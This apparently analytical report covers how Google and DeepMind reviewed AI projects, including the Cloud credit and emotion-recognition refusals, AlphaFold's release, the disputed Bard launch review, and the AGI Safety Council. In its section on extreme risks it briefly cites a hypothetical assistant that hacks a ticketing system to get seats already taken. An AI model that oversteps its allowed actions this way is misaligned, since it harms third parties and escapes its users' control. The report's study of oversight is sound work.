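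It also led to the Celebrity Recognition API, which Cloud spent several years developing for media companies that wanted to find famous people in their film and video archives. Google commissioned a human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a nonprofit, which warned that customers might repurpose the tool for surveillance. The product team adopted BSR's recommendations. Google sells the tool only to customers it has vetted and uses a narrow definition of "celebrity". Customers cannot add people to the list of celebrities, even for private use, and celebrities can have themselves removed from it.

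Cloud then asked the ATRC for approval and released the product after getting it. By July 2020 Google was publicly describing the tool as new. This is the clearest public example of the ATRC's approval power, because Cloud could not release a finished design without the council's consent. The 2018 decision had blocked the general product, but as a precedent it also gave developers a fairly good idea of how to get a limited one approved.

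### Lending and emotion recognition

In September 2020 a financial firm wanted Google Cloud to help it decide whom to lend money to. Cloud wanted a share of the market for AI credit scoring, which it expected to become worth billions of dollars a year. According to Reuters, a Cloud ethics committee known internally as Lemonaid voted unanimously against the project that October. Its members thought that a system trained on past lending would risk repeating discrimination against people of color and other marginalized groups.

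The vote was consistent with other decisions at Google Cloud. Google later wrote that Cloud's product committee had decided against a creditworthiness product in 2019, for similar reasons, and had confirmed that decision in mid-2020. Cloud's deal committee turned down many proposals for custom credit systems that same year. The company then paused all custom AI work on creditworthiness until it could deal with the risks.

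The two accounts differ on who refused the firm. Reuters described Lemonaid as about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers who reviewed potential deals, whereas Google's deal committee had four executives. The membership may have changed between 2020 and 2021, or Reuters may have been describing the product committee. In both accounts Cloud made the decision itself, and neither describes the ATRC as taking part.

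This is probably the best evidence that reviewers could cost Google money, because the committee said no even though a paying customer was waiting and the division wanted the market. The decision may also have been partly self-interested, since a biased lending system could have brought lawsuits and bad publicity to Google as well as to the lender. Google had always presented the pause as temporary, and the committee told the sales team that Cloud hoped to develop credit applications someday. The pause was still in force at the end of 2021, and it is unclear whether Google has since lifted it.

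In 2020 the ATRC held back new services that would infer people's emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different emotions. Gennai told Reuters that such inferences could be insensitive. The decision applied to new services, but Google had since 2015 offered a tool that sorted photographs of people by four expressions: joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. In 2021 Cloud's other ethics committee, known as Iced Tea, put that tool under review.

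Reuters did not report how the review ended, and there seems to be no public statement on how long the ban on new services lasted. The review of the old tool does show that Google could apply its AI Principles to products that predated them.

Reuters called Google's refusals, and similar ones by Microsoft and IBM, "vetoes". The word is a little strong for Google's, because the company remained free to restart the work. Still, a pause of a year or more can matter a good deal, since it can be long enough for a customer to go to a competitor.

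### Speech, language and image models

The ruling on synthetic speech grew out of the 2019 research paper. Reviewers let Google's researchers publish it, but Google did not plan to release the code or the models because people might use them to imitate someone's voice. RESIN later sent several other speech projects to the executive council. By July 2020 the council had settled on a company-wide policy. Products could use the technology if users consented and the device had suitable privacy and security protections, but Google would not open-source the models.

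The council turned a decision about one paper into a rule for every team, which is how Google said its precedents should work. Google Cloud's speech service and Google Lens, an image-search app, followed the policy. Later progress reports from 2021 and 2022 don't seem to mention the policy, so it is unclear what happened to it.

In 2021 the ATRC considered large language models, which produce text and now power most chatbots. It allowed research to continue "cautiously" but ruled that Google should not launch such a model without a full AI Principles review. This made a previously optional review mandatory for these models. LaMDA, a language model for conversation, had gone through eleven reviews by the end of 2022, including some for an app that let people outside Google try it. Google reviewed the Bard chatbot in 2023.

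Google also described the review of Imagen, its text-to-image model, in unusual detail. Reviewers worried about deepfakes, pornography and stereotypes, and Google at first prevented the model from generating people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried it were disappointed, partly because other companies' models could generate people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could reliably identify the photorealistic ones. Google relaxed the rule so that Imagen could generate people as long as no realistic face appeared.

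The company still did not release Imagen to the public in 2022. It found that the model tended to produce people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. RESIN advised on how to make the model available outside Google, but the published account does not mention the ATRC, so the decision seems to have come from the researchers and reviewers. Google said it would not release the model "at this time" and did not say what level of bias it would accept later.

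The Imagen case shows how testing can settle part of a dispute. Reviewers had objected to realistic faces, and the researchers could measure whether a filter caught them. Stereotypes were harder to test for, because researchers had done comparatively little work on measuring social bias in such models. The complaint about other companies' models had nothing to do with whether Imagen was safe, but it would become harder to ignore as competitors released more of their work.

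### Hundreds of reviews and an unknown number of refusals

Google's published counts look like this:

| Period | Reviews | What Google said about the results |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2018 | More than 100 | Most projects complied, some changed, and Google held back a small number |
| Year to mid-2019 | Hundreds | Three examples, all of which went ahead |
| Mid-2019 to 2020 | Hundreds | Three examples, all of which went ahead with limits |
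| 2021 | No total | Several refusals and pauses, without numbers |
| 2022 | Hundreds | The majority got approval if teams followed the suggestions |
| 2023 | More than 500 | Bard was among the projects |

The last figure comes from OODA Loop, which attributes it to an annual report Google published in January 2024, the month the company split RESIN. Even if "hundreds" means only 200 each time, reviewers completed more than 1,000 reviews in total.

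A single project could have several reviews, however, and LaMDA alone accounted for eleven. Google also did not say how many AI projects it had in total, so the counts do not show whether RESIN reviewed most of them or only a small fraction. A rise from year to year could mean that reviewers had become more thorough or that Google was building more AI.

The largest gap is the number of refusals. Google came closest to giving a figure in 2018, when it said it had held back "a small number" of uses. Its 2022 statement about a majority is hard to interpret because it follows a description of fairness consultations and may refer only to those. The statement is also compatible with anything from a few refusals to nearly half. Google did not publish how many cases reached the ATRC or how often the executives disagreed with RESIN.

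Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that company ethics committees could be better than any other solution if they became transparent and independent, but thought this unrealistic and favored external oversight. Google could have met part of the demand for transparency without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many projects its reviewers approved, changed and refused each year. Without those figures, outsiders can judge the reviews only by perhaps half a dozen known refusals and pauses, most of which Google itself chose to describe.

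## DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council

DeepMind had its own reviewers, separate from the Google employees who applied the AI Principles. From about 2018 they met as a small internal group, which was later named the Institutional Review Committee (IRC) and then, apparently, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). Most of what outsiders know about its work comes from one case, the release of the protein-modeling system AlphaFold.

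### From an unnamed group to a council

Lila Ibrahim became DeepMind's first chief operating officer in 2018. In *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly*, Ibrahim (2022) wrote that one of her first initiatives was to formalize a group of leaders from several disciplines who advised on the risks and social effects of DeepMind's research. She also wrote of "evolving" DeepMind's ethical governance, so a looser arrangement probably existed before she arrived, though she did not describe it.

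For its first several meetings, the group had no name or specific objective. Ibrahim wanted its members to talk candidly about responsibility before they settled on a purpose, and she thought the trust this created made later discussions more open. Starting without an objective also meant that the group had no defined power over projects at first.

By September 2022 DeepMind was calling it the Institutional Review Committee. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) described a committee of rotating specialists, which sounds less senior than Ibrahim's "leadership group" of four months earlier. Ibrahim also co-wrote the later account, so both probably describe the same body, perhaps with a core of executives and a changing set of experts.

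The name resembles that of the institutional review boards in American medicine, but no outside rule gave DeepMind's committee their veto.

The current name dates from between June 2023 and September 2024. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023), based on an interview with Ibrahim two months after the merger with Google Brain, mentions only "an internal review committee". The earliest public use of the new name seems to be in Belias's September 2024 slides, *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*. Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced or explained the change. But it calls the RSC its "longstanding" review group, and the two remits nearly match, since the IRC evaluated "projects, papers, and collaborations" and the RSC evaluates "research, projects and collaborations".

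The rules that the reviewers apply did change. In 2022 the committee worked with DeepMind's Operating Principles, which the laboratory had written for itself as a "research-driven science company". They contained six commitments:

- social benefit;
- scientific excellence and integrity;
- safety and ethics;
- accountability to people;
- sharing knowledge responsibly;
- diversity, equity and inclusion.

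The four refusals that followed covered the same subjects as Google's 2018 list. By September 2024, the council was assessing projects against Google's AI Principles instead.

This can't have made much difference at first, since DeepMind had always described its own principles as consistent with Google's. But DeepMind no longer controlled the text, so when Google rewrote the AI Principles in February 2025, the council's standard changed too, whether or not its members agreed.

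The merger's effect on the council's reach is less certain. Before April 2023, DeepMind's committee reviewed DeepMind's work, and Google Brain's projects presumably went through Google's own reviews. The RSC's remit covers the research of "Google DeepMind", which on a plain reading includes everything the former Brain researchers do there. However, the remit does not guarantee that the council sees all of it, and there seems to be no public account of how Brain's teams joined the process.

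### Who sits on it and what it sees

Google DeepMind has named only two of the council's members, its co-chairs Ibrahim and Helen King. King was the laboratory's senior director of responsibility in August 2024, when Robertson (2024) interviewed her for *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Helen King*. She has since become a vice president. It is unclear when she became co-chair.

DeepMind has published only the professions of the other members. In 2022 the committee included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy professionals. As far as public descriptions show, it had no members from outside the company. Members rotated, but DeepMind did not say how long they served or who chose them.

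Rotating the committee's members lets a laboratory that works on both protein structures and chatbots bring in people who understand the project at hand. Those researchers also take the habit of review back to their own teams. But a member who arrives for a few months will not know how the committee handled a similar paper two years earlier, unless someone has kept a record and shows it to them.

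The IRC met every two weeks. It is unknown whether the RSC has kept this schedule. A committee that meets this often can hardly study every paper and partnership of a large laboratory in depth, so someone must choose what it discusses. DeepMind has not published the criteria for that choice. If researchers have to submit only the projects that a manager considers sensitive, the committee mostly sees problems that somebody has already noticed. Requiring them to submit every project would let the committee find problems that the project team has missed.

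Under its current remit, the RSC advises and partners with teams on "our highest impact work". This suggests that the council chooses projects by importance, at least for the more intensive part of its job. But impact is hard to predict in research, and this approach works best for projects that are already well known within DeepMind.

### AlphaFold: the risks and the outside experts

AlphaFold certainly passed any such filter. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape strongly affects what it can do. Determining one shape by experiment used to take months or years, according to Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Translational Institute in TNW's article. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence.

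In 2020 DeepMind was preparing to enter AlphaFold in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have only just determined. The team realized that AlphaFold might do extremely well. CASP measured the accuracy of predictions but did not assess whether publishing them was wise.

DeepMind lacked expertise in several relevant areas, so it consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. King later told Robertson that pharmaceutical experts also took part. The specialists gave opinions on a specific unreleased system, which Google's eight external advisers of 2019 never had the chance to do. Mai (2024), in *Building AI that benefits humanity*, a Google Cloud marketing article, adds that the consultation began at an early stage, when advice is easiest to follow.

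The most serious worry was that someone might use AlphaFold to cause harm with proteins, by accident or on purpose. DeepMind began cautiously and considered how the system might combine with existing technologies or later advances. After the discussions with experts, it concluded that AlphaFold would not make such harm meaningfully easier, because many practical barriers remained. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not list the barriers, but one is presumably that a person who wanted to misuse a predicted structure would still have to make something in a laboratory.

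This reasoning explains why DeepMind could publish its code even though Google's reviewers had refused in 2019 to release code for synthetic speech, which is enough on its own to imitate somebody's voice. But the argument depends on the state of the surrounding technology, and DeepMind acknowledged that future advances would need their own careful evaluation.

The second issue, which may have mattered more to users, was whether to release predictions in which AlphaFold had low confidence. Its confidence varies across the parts of a protein, and DeepMind had considered leaving the uncertain predictions out. That could have kept biologists from wasting a lot of work on wrong structures, but the outside experts wanted DeepMind to keep the predictions and attach a well-calibrated measure of confidence to each part, so that users could decide when to rely on a prediction and when to try another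 method.

They also had a good scientific reason. Some proteins, or parts of them, are disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape. According to TNW, low confidence from AlphaFold is a good sign of disorder, so the predictions DeepMind had thought of removing contained useful information. A committee of DeepMind employees might have worked this out alone, but according to the published account, experimental biologists had to persuade them.

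The experts also asked who would benefit. Research on neglected tropical diseases, which mainly affect poorer countries, often gets less funding than it should. Free software alone could widen the gap if well-funded laboratories were better able to use it. The experts urged DeepMind to seek out groups in these fields and give them practical help.

### AlphaFold: the decision

The IRC then "endorsed" a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in Nature with open-source code, and soon added an online notebook where anyone could enter a protein sequence and get a structure. It built a free database with EMBL-EBI, the bioinformatics institute of a European public research laboratory, and prominently labeled high- and low-confidence regions. It also partnered with groups such as the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which was working on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis.

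The database opened on July 22, 2021, according to EMBL (2021). It began with more than 350,000 predicted structures, including those for all human proteins (EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures*). By September 2022 it held over 200 million structures, covering nearly every catalogued protein. EMBL (2025) announced in October 2025 that the two organizations had renewed the partnership.

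DeepMind could not easily have withdrawn any of this, because open-source code, unlike a cloud service that a company can stop selling, stays in circulation once thousands of people have copied it. The review before release was therefore the only one that could have prevented harm. In September 2022, DeepMind said it knew of no misuse or harm related to AlphaFold. This is somewhat reassuring, but a developer would not necessarily hear about misuse of a tool that anyone can download.

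The case is strong evidence of good consultation because the outsiders saw the question early, disagreed with a plan, and changed it. The evidence would be stronger if DeepMind had named them or described their disagreements. "Many" of them argued for free and widespread access, but DeepMind did not say what the rest argued for.

DeepMind's account of the case gives much less detail about the committee itself. It credits the experts with the persuading and mentions the IRC near the end, as endorsing the result. The committee's members may have shaped the options, insisted on the consultation or sent the team back to do more work, but none of this is on record. The account also does not mention a proposal to keep AlphaFold private or restrict it to approved users, so it is unclear whether the committee ever had a real choice about releasing it. The project team wanted to share the system,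 and many of the experts wanted the team to share more, so the outcome could have been the same even if the committee had no power to refuse.

An example of a refusal would be more informative, but DeepMind does not seem to have published one. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that committee members "regularly" suggested research and applications to "change or slow", but gave no example. There appears to be no public account of the committee delaying a language model or a paper that is nearly as detailed as the account of AlphaFold. Even for AlphaFold 3, a later model, Google DeepMind mentions the teaching materials and the free server that outside scientists can use, but not what the council advised.

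### Evaluating, advising and partnering

The descriptions consistently use mild verbs. Ibrahim wrote that the group "advises". In the account of AlphaFold, members suggest, highlight and endorse. The RSC now "evaluates" work against the AI Principles, "advising and partnering with research and product teams". Google has used firmer language for other bodies. It said that its executive council, the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), could stop a project, and it describes the Launch Review forum as approving model releases.

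The public record shows only that the RSC has advisory power, and nobody outside Google DeepMind can hold it to a power it has never claimed in public. The council may still be able to refuse some things, because an evaluation can have consequences that a public web page omits. For instance, a research team might not be allowed to publish until the council has finished. The word "endorsed" is especially ambiguous, since it could mean giving a plan a required signature or just saying that one likes it.

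"Partnering" with teams can create a conflict of interest. If a council member helps a team choose the safeguards for a new model and the council later evaluates them, the member has a reason to think they are good enough. Auditors avoid this conflict by staying out of the design work. The council has evidently accepted the risk in exchange for earlier influence. This is defensible in research, where a reviewer who sees only the finished paper can do little more than ask for a discussion of its limitations.

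The council probably drew more authority from its co-chairs' other jobs than from its remit. As chief operating officer, Ibrahim led operations, governance and ethics, policy, communications, and personnel, according to the World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim*. A council warning to a research lead therefore also came from a senior executive whose cooperation the project might need. Neither co-chair ran the research groups that built the models, so they were not reviewing their own launches.

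This kind of authority, though, goes with the person when they change jobs. The executive who chaired the discussion of a project's risks was also responsible for presenting that project to governments and the press. This might have made her stricter, because she would have to answer for a scandal, or more lenient, because she also had to announce the successes.

Google DeepMind has not said who can overrule the council. Demis Hassabis, chief executive until August 2026, could presumably have gone ahead against its advice, as could his superior, Sundar Pichai. If the council only advises, a manager who disagrees can proceed without overruling it.

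King raised a different difficulty in 2024, when Robertson asked her to name an overhyped technology. She chose the tools for evaluating AI systems, which she thought were getting attention somewhat too early. She called them crucial for managing risk but said the field did not fully understand what makes an evaluation good. That limits how confident the council can be in its decisions. For AlphaFold, it could at least rely on CASP to establish how well the system worked, but there is no such contest with agreed answers for a general chatbot. If the tests are inconclusive, the decision depends on the judgment of the people taking part, so it matters a good deal who they are and whether they have the authority to insist on their view.

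### Two review systems in one company

In 2021 and 2022, Google and DeepMind were running separate reviews under similar rules. The published procedures compare as follows:

| | DeepMind's IRC | Google's AI Principles reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | DeepMind's Operating Principles | Google's AI Principles |
| Reviewers | Rotating specialists from DeepMind | A permanent central team, plus committees for Cloud, devices and health |
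| How cases arrived | Not published | Any employee could ask, and the central team looked for risky projects |
| Meetings | Every two weeks | No general schedule published |
| Past decisions | Use not described | A searchable internal library |
| Hardest cases | No higher body described | The ATRC |
| Published results | One case in detail, no totals | Hundreds of reviews in most years, some refusals and pauses |

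Google's system was more developed than DeepMind's in almost every row of the table. DeepMind's strength was its use of outsiders, and it described consulting 30 experts on one release. Google commissioned a human rights assessment of its celebrity recognition tool, but it does not appear to have described consulting that many experts on a release.

Some of the difference comes from the two organizations' work. DeepMind mostly produced research, and research committees usually decide whether and how to publish. Google Cloud's reviewers dealt with customers who wanted to buy things, so people could estimate the sales lost when the reviewers refused. What a laboratory loses by publishing a paper six months late is much harder to estimate.

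Neither company seems to have published a rule for dividing reviews between them. Most likely, DeepMind's committee reviewed research inside the laboratory, and Google products built on that research went through Google's process before launch. Some projects would then have had two reviews, with different reviewers and slightly different principles. If the reviewers had disagreed, Google's decision would presumably have prevailed, because Google controlled the product.

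By September 2024, the RSC had begun applying the AI Principles within the laboratory. Google had split its central review team in January of that year, and some of that team's work may have passed to the RSC, but no public statement connects the two changes. DeepMind also added an AGI Safety Council alongside the RSC.

### The council after the 2026 reorganization

Both co-chairs' positions have changed since then. Ibrahim moved from chief operating officer to chief AI readiness officer in January 2026, according to TIME's *Lila Ibrahim* (2026). Her new role is to anticipate what future systems might do, make sure her teams have researched the implications, and help test and set policies when those capabilities arrive. She also works with governments' AI safety institutes. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's web page still listed her as chief operating officer and co-chair.

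She remained at the laboratory in August, when Hassabis handed its daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Fortune (2026) described her that month as one of its most senior remaining executives. TIME's profile of late August does not mention the RSC, though the readiness job would fit well with chairing a review council. She no longer runs the laboratory's operations, a role that probably gave her much of her influence over its projects.

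King's position is less clear. In late August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move from the laboratory to Google's Global Affairs division in early September. This is presumably King's team. If she moved with it and remained co-chair of the RSC, one co-chair would be in the laboratory and the other in the division that handles Google's lobbying.

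Google does not appear to have said whether the council still meets or who leads it. The August messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis covered models, products and new appointments but not the review of research. The council could have continued unchanged, moved to Global Affairs with the responsibility team, or stopped meeting.

Kavukcuoglu knows the process well, since he co-wrote the AlphaFold account with four others. In 2024 he compared AI to airplanes and bridges, which engineers design to be safe from the beginning (Mai). That comparison supports involving reviewers early, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold, but it could also be used to argue for leaving safety to the engineers.

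## The Bard launch review of 2023

The clearest public dispute over these reviews concerns Bard, the chatbot that Google opened to the public in March 2023 and later renamed Gemini. Google had not yet merged its two AI labs, and the reviewers belonged to its own Responsible Innovation team (RESIN). According to press reports, two of the reviewers wanted to stop the launch, and their director changed what they had written.

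### From "code red" to an experiment

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red". In January, current and former employees of Google and Meta described pressure to move faster, possibly at the expense of safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

The fullest account of the following months is *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal and based on internal documents and statements from 18 current and former workers. Employees said Google's leaders expected the public to forgive flaws in new products if the company called the products "experiments".

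In December, RESIN's director, Jen Gennai, told her team that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and they still had to reach 100 percent in some categories, such as child safety. She suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

It is unclear what these percentages measured or whether Google formally adopted the lower figure. Lowering a threshold is not improper in itself, since requiring near-perfect fairness might have blocked every chatbot, but Gennai proposed the compromise to the people who would have to judge the products.

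Google announced Bard on February 6 as an "experimental conversational A.I. service" built on its LaMDA model (Fortune, 2023). At first, only selected outside testers could use it. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said Google had hesitated because it did not think the technology was ready to be a product, though he thought it was great for demonstrations (ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*).

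Employees also tested Bard and complained about it informally, separately from RESIN's review. One called it "a pathological liar", according to screenshots that Bloomberg reviewed. Another wrote that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. In February an employee posted a message that read "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

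On March 2, Sundar Pichai and Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, took questions at a company-wide meeting. Both insisted that Bard had not launched yet. Pichai added that "when we launch, we'll make clear it's an experimental product", according to *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023), a CNBC report based on audio of the meeting. Google had therefore settled on the "experimental" label by the start of March, the month RESIN's reviewers submitted their assessment.

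### The assessment and the edit

Business Insider India's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) summarizes an April New York Times report that two reviewers working under Gennai had recommended blocking Bard's release. The reviewers worried that Bard produced false or dangerous statements, and they did not think its safeguards had made it ready. They wrote this in a March risk evaluation, according to two people familiar with the process. People who spoke to the Times also said that Gennai had removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks.

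Bloomberg's sources, also unnamed, gave a slightly different account, in which Gennai "overruled" an evaluation that had found Bard unready because it could cause harm. A director who overrules her reviewers can leave their opinion on file, where her superiors can read it and ask why she disagreed. If she edits the document instead, her superiors may never learn of the objection.

Fox Business' *Former Google employee* gave a third account in 2024. Its unnamed source, whom Fox described as a high-level former employee, said that the reviewers had called the model unsafe and that Gennai had edited their responses before sending the product to leadership. The source also said that some employees had wanted to examine Bard's training data because early results worried them, but were told that Google had to get to market because it was losing to ChatGPT. This person may also have been a source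 for the earlier reports, so the three may not be independent.

No outlet appears to have published either version of the assessment. The screenshots and audio are good evidence of what employees thought of Bard and how executives planned to present it, but they do not show what Gennai deleted. The only public account of the deletions comes from unnamed people. Gennai did confirm that she changed the assessment before passing it on.

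### Gennai's and Google's replies

Gennai gave Insider and Bloomberg much the same explanation. She said she had "added to the list of potential risks" and escalated the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. The decision was not hers alone, she said, and the group had found it appropriate to go ahead with a "limited experimental launch". The conditions for the launch were continued training of the model, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers.

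She also told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. Fox later reported her related defense that Bard was a preview and that such review steps were not typical for demonstrations. Fox's source rejected this in crude terms.

Google told Insider that it was pleased with Bard's early reception and that users and commentators recognized it had released the chatbot "conservatively, with significant caution and limits". Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel told Bloomberg that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI Principles. In 2024 Google dismissed the claims in the Fox article as old, inaccurate and the view of a single former employee. Fox did have only one source, but the Times had at least two.

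Gennai's account and her critics' could both be true, since she could have added risks to the list and also deleted the recommendation. She was entitled to delete it if the reviewers' job was only to list risks, because a recommendation did not belong in that document. But if they were supposed to judge whether Bard should launch, she removed their main conclusion.

There was also a reasonable case for launching Bard. Some employees believed that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google could also change or withdraw Bard after release, which DeepMind could not do with AlphaFold's open-source code. In its description of Bard, Google said that technical guardrails screened the answers and trained reviewers assessed flagged ones. Reviewing flagged answers helps later users, but not someone who has already followed bad diving advice.

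Bard, which launched as a limited experiment, is now called Gemini and is one of Google's biggest consumer products. Google does not appear to have described any review of when Bard should stop being an experiment.

Gennai did not name the group that made the decision. It was probably the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), since Google had described that council's members in almost the same words. If so, Kent Walker was responsible for both stages of the review.

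### What the reviewers could have stopped

The least likely reading of "overruled" is that RESIN had a veto and lost it. A veto that a director or a group of executives can set aside is at most approval power, and Google had never published a rule that made a launch depend on RESIN's consent. The ATRC's 2021 ruling on large language models required a full review before launch but, as far as is publicly known, did not require the review to be favorable.

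Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* likewise reports that most teams did not have to seek RESIN's guidance. A company that lets most teams skip a review seems unlikely to treat the reviewers' refusal as final.

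A second possibility is that the senior leaders weighed the advice and declined it. Executives often do this with advisory bodies, and the conditions these leaders attached suggest that they took at least some of the risks seriously. But they could weigh the recommendation only if they knew about it, and if the Times's sources are right, it was missing from the document that Gennai sent up. The executives must have known that many employees disliked Bard, but a post on an internal message board is easier to dismiss than a written recommendation from the two people assigned to assess the product.

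The third reading is that Google had already narrowed the question from whether to launch Bard to how to launch it. Gennai's reply to the Times supports this most directly, though it is also the reply that best excuses the edit. Bloomberg's sources said that managers had told the employees responsible for safety and ethics not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools. At the March meeting, Pichai talked about when Bard would launch, not whether it would. Google's 2022 progress report, which referred to "launch guidance" and did not list refusal as an outcome, also fits this reading.

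This reading doesn't easily explain why the two reviewers made a recommendation anyway. They may not have been told about the limit, or they may have thought the danger serious enough to ignore the limit. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that people in ethical AI are "literally hired" to say when something is not ready for the public. A reviewer who saw the job that way would have found it strange to list Bard's dangers without giving an opinion on its release. And if Gennai set the limit only after reading the reviewers' answer, it was a reason to discard that answer rather than a narrowing of the question they had been asked.

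The third reading still fits the public evidence best, but some internal records could change that:

- The reviewers' instructions, if dated, would show whether anyone had told them in advance not to judge the launch.
- The assessment's edit history would show what Gennai removed as well as what she added.
- The papers and minutes of the senior group would show whether its members knew that the reviewers wanted to block Bard.
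- Older assessments, such as those of LaMDA, would show what reviewers normally wrote. If they routinely included a recommendation on release, Bard was an exception.
- The full text of the ATRC's 2021 ruling would show whether a language model needed a favorable review or just a completed one.

Google's annual report counted Bard among the projects that RESIN reviewed in 2023, as OODA Loop noted, and a reader would naturally assume that the reviewers could have rejected it. A narrower review can still be useful, and this one may have produced better guardrails and clearer warnings, but it gives the public less assurance than its name suggests.

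### Reviews after Bard

In 2023, Google began conducting AI Principles reviews for all generative AI projects, according to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), so a team building a chatbot could no longer treat the review as optional. The number of reviews more than doubled, to over 500, so the previous year's "hundreds" was probably about 250 at most.

Google also set up a cross-company process that checked early product designs against legal requirements, expected legislation, technical standards and the AI Principles. A common policy listed content that no generative AI product should create, such as hate speech or material that helps people obtain dangerous goods. When reviewers found a problem, the product team could add safety filters, refine the model or change its policies. The update describes the reviews as "tailored guidance" and does not mention a power to reject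 products. The reviewers covered more products, but there is no sign that they gained more authority.

Some decisions became more permissive. In 2022 Google had stopped its Imagen model from generating realistic faces. In 2023 it weighed the danger of deepfakes against the value small businesses and creators get from realistic images of people, and decided to make the technology available with strict testing and filters.

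The company was also moving AI reviews into its general system for managing business risks. Fox's source claimed that the assessments had shifted from how a model might affect users to the risk it posed to Google. The move makes this claim more plausible, but Google's reviewers were still assessing harms to other people, including unfair bias and misinformation. Harm to users can also be a risk to the company, at least if the press or a regulator learns of it.

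The same source said reviews were assigned haphazardly. Employees submitted cases through an online form called CHAOS (Case Assessment and Operation Sync), which sent no alerts and usually set no deadlines. A case could be left with someone on leave, many reviewers had no technical background, and product teams could refuse requests for tests. This is one person's account, and Google disputed the article's description of how it launches products. If the account is accurate, doubling the number of reviews would have made these problems worse.

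Google did not link any of the changes to the dispute over Bard, and the number of generative AI products it was building would be enough to explain most of them. It did use Bard to try out the "generative AI system card", a new kind of public document that outlines what a product can do and where it falls short. The first card covered the version of Bard released in December 2023, nine months after the contested launch.

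## The AGI Safety Council and the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council (ASC) deals with large-scale dangers from AI, such as systems that undermine human control. In May 2024, the laboratory published the Frontier Safety Framework, a protocol for testing its strongest models for severe risks and deciding what action the results require. Some releases need approval under the Framework, but since September 2025 Google DeepMind has not named the body that gives it.

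### A council for extreme risks

The earliest public mention of the ASC seems to be a Google DeepMind job advertisement for an "AGI Safety Manager", who would run the council's operations and write the analyses and reports behind its decisions. The advertisement gives no year, but its deadline, Monday, May 6, fits 2024. The manager would be the council's "first operational hire" and help define how it worked, so the ASC was probably new or had operated without staff. The job was in another team, Responsible Development & Innovation.

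According to the advertisement, the ASC is concerned with extreme risk from AGI through misuse, misalignment or structural risks. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Misalignment means that the system pursues a goal its users did not intend. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, companies and AI systems, often with none of them clearly at fault.

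Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, leads the council. The laboratory does not appear to have named any other member, or to have said who appoints members or how often the council meets.

The ASC is separate from the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which does research and builds safeguards. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe that team as the laboratory's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI. In 2024 Legg was its executive sponsor, and some of its members worked on the Framework and tested models for dangerous capabilities. He therefore knew the team's work well, but was also partly responsible for work that his council might have to judge.

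Dragan and colleagues wrote that the ASC analyzes AGI risk and best practices and makes recommendations on safety measures. This is advisory power.

The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) has a wider remit than the ASC, so it would deal with a protein model or a biased image generator, which would hardly concern the ASC. According to Dragan and colleagues, the two councils work closely together to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations. A powerful new Gemini model would presumably concern both, and Google DeepMind has not explained whose opinion would count for more if they disagreed.

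### What counts as a critical capability

The Framework is built around critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a level, the laboratory identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm, then determines the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so.

In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025), for example, a model reached "Cyber uplift level 1" if it could cut the resources needed for high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more compared with the AI tools of 2024. High-impact attacks included disrupting key systems at an organization with strong defenses.

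The laboratory changed this definition in September 2025. A model now reaches the level if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The new definition is better in some ways, because a large saving on an attack that nobody wants to carry out does little damage. But an outside expert could at least have tried to measure the tenfold saving in the old definition. The new threshold depends on Google's own estimate of how many attacks would follow and how bad they would be, and on what it counts as "severe".

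### From the first test to release

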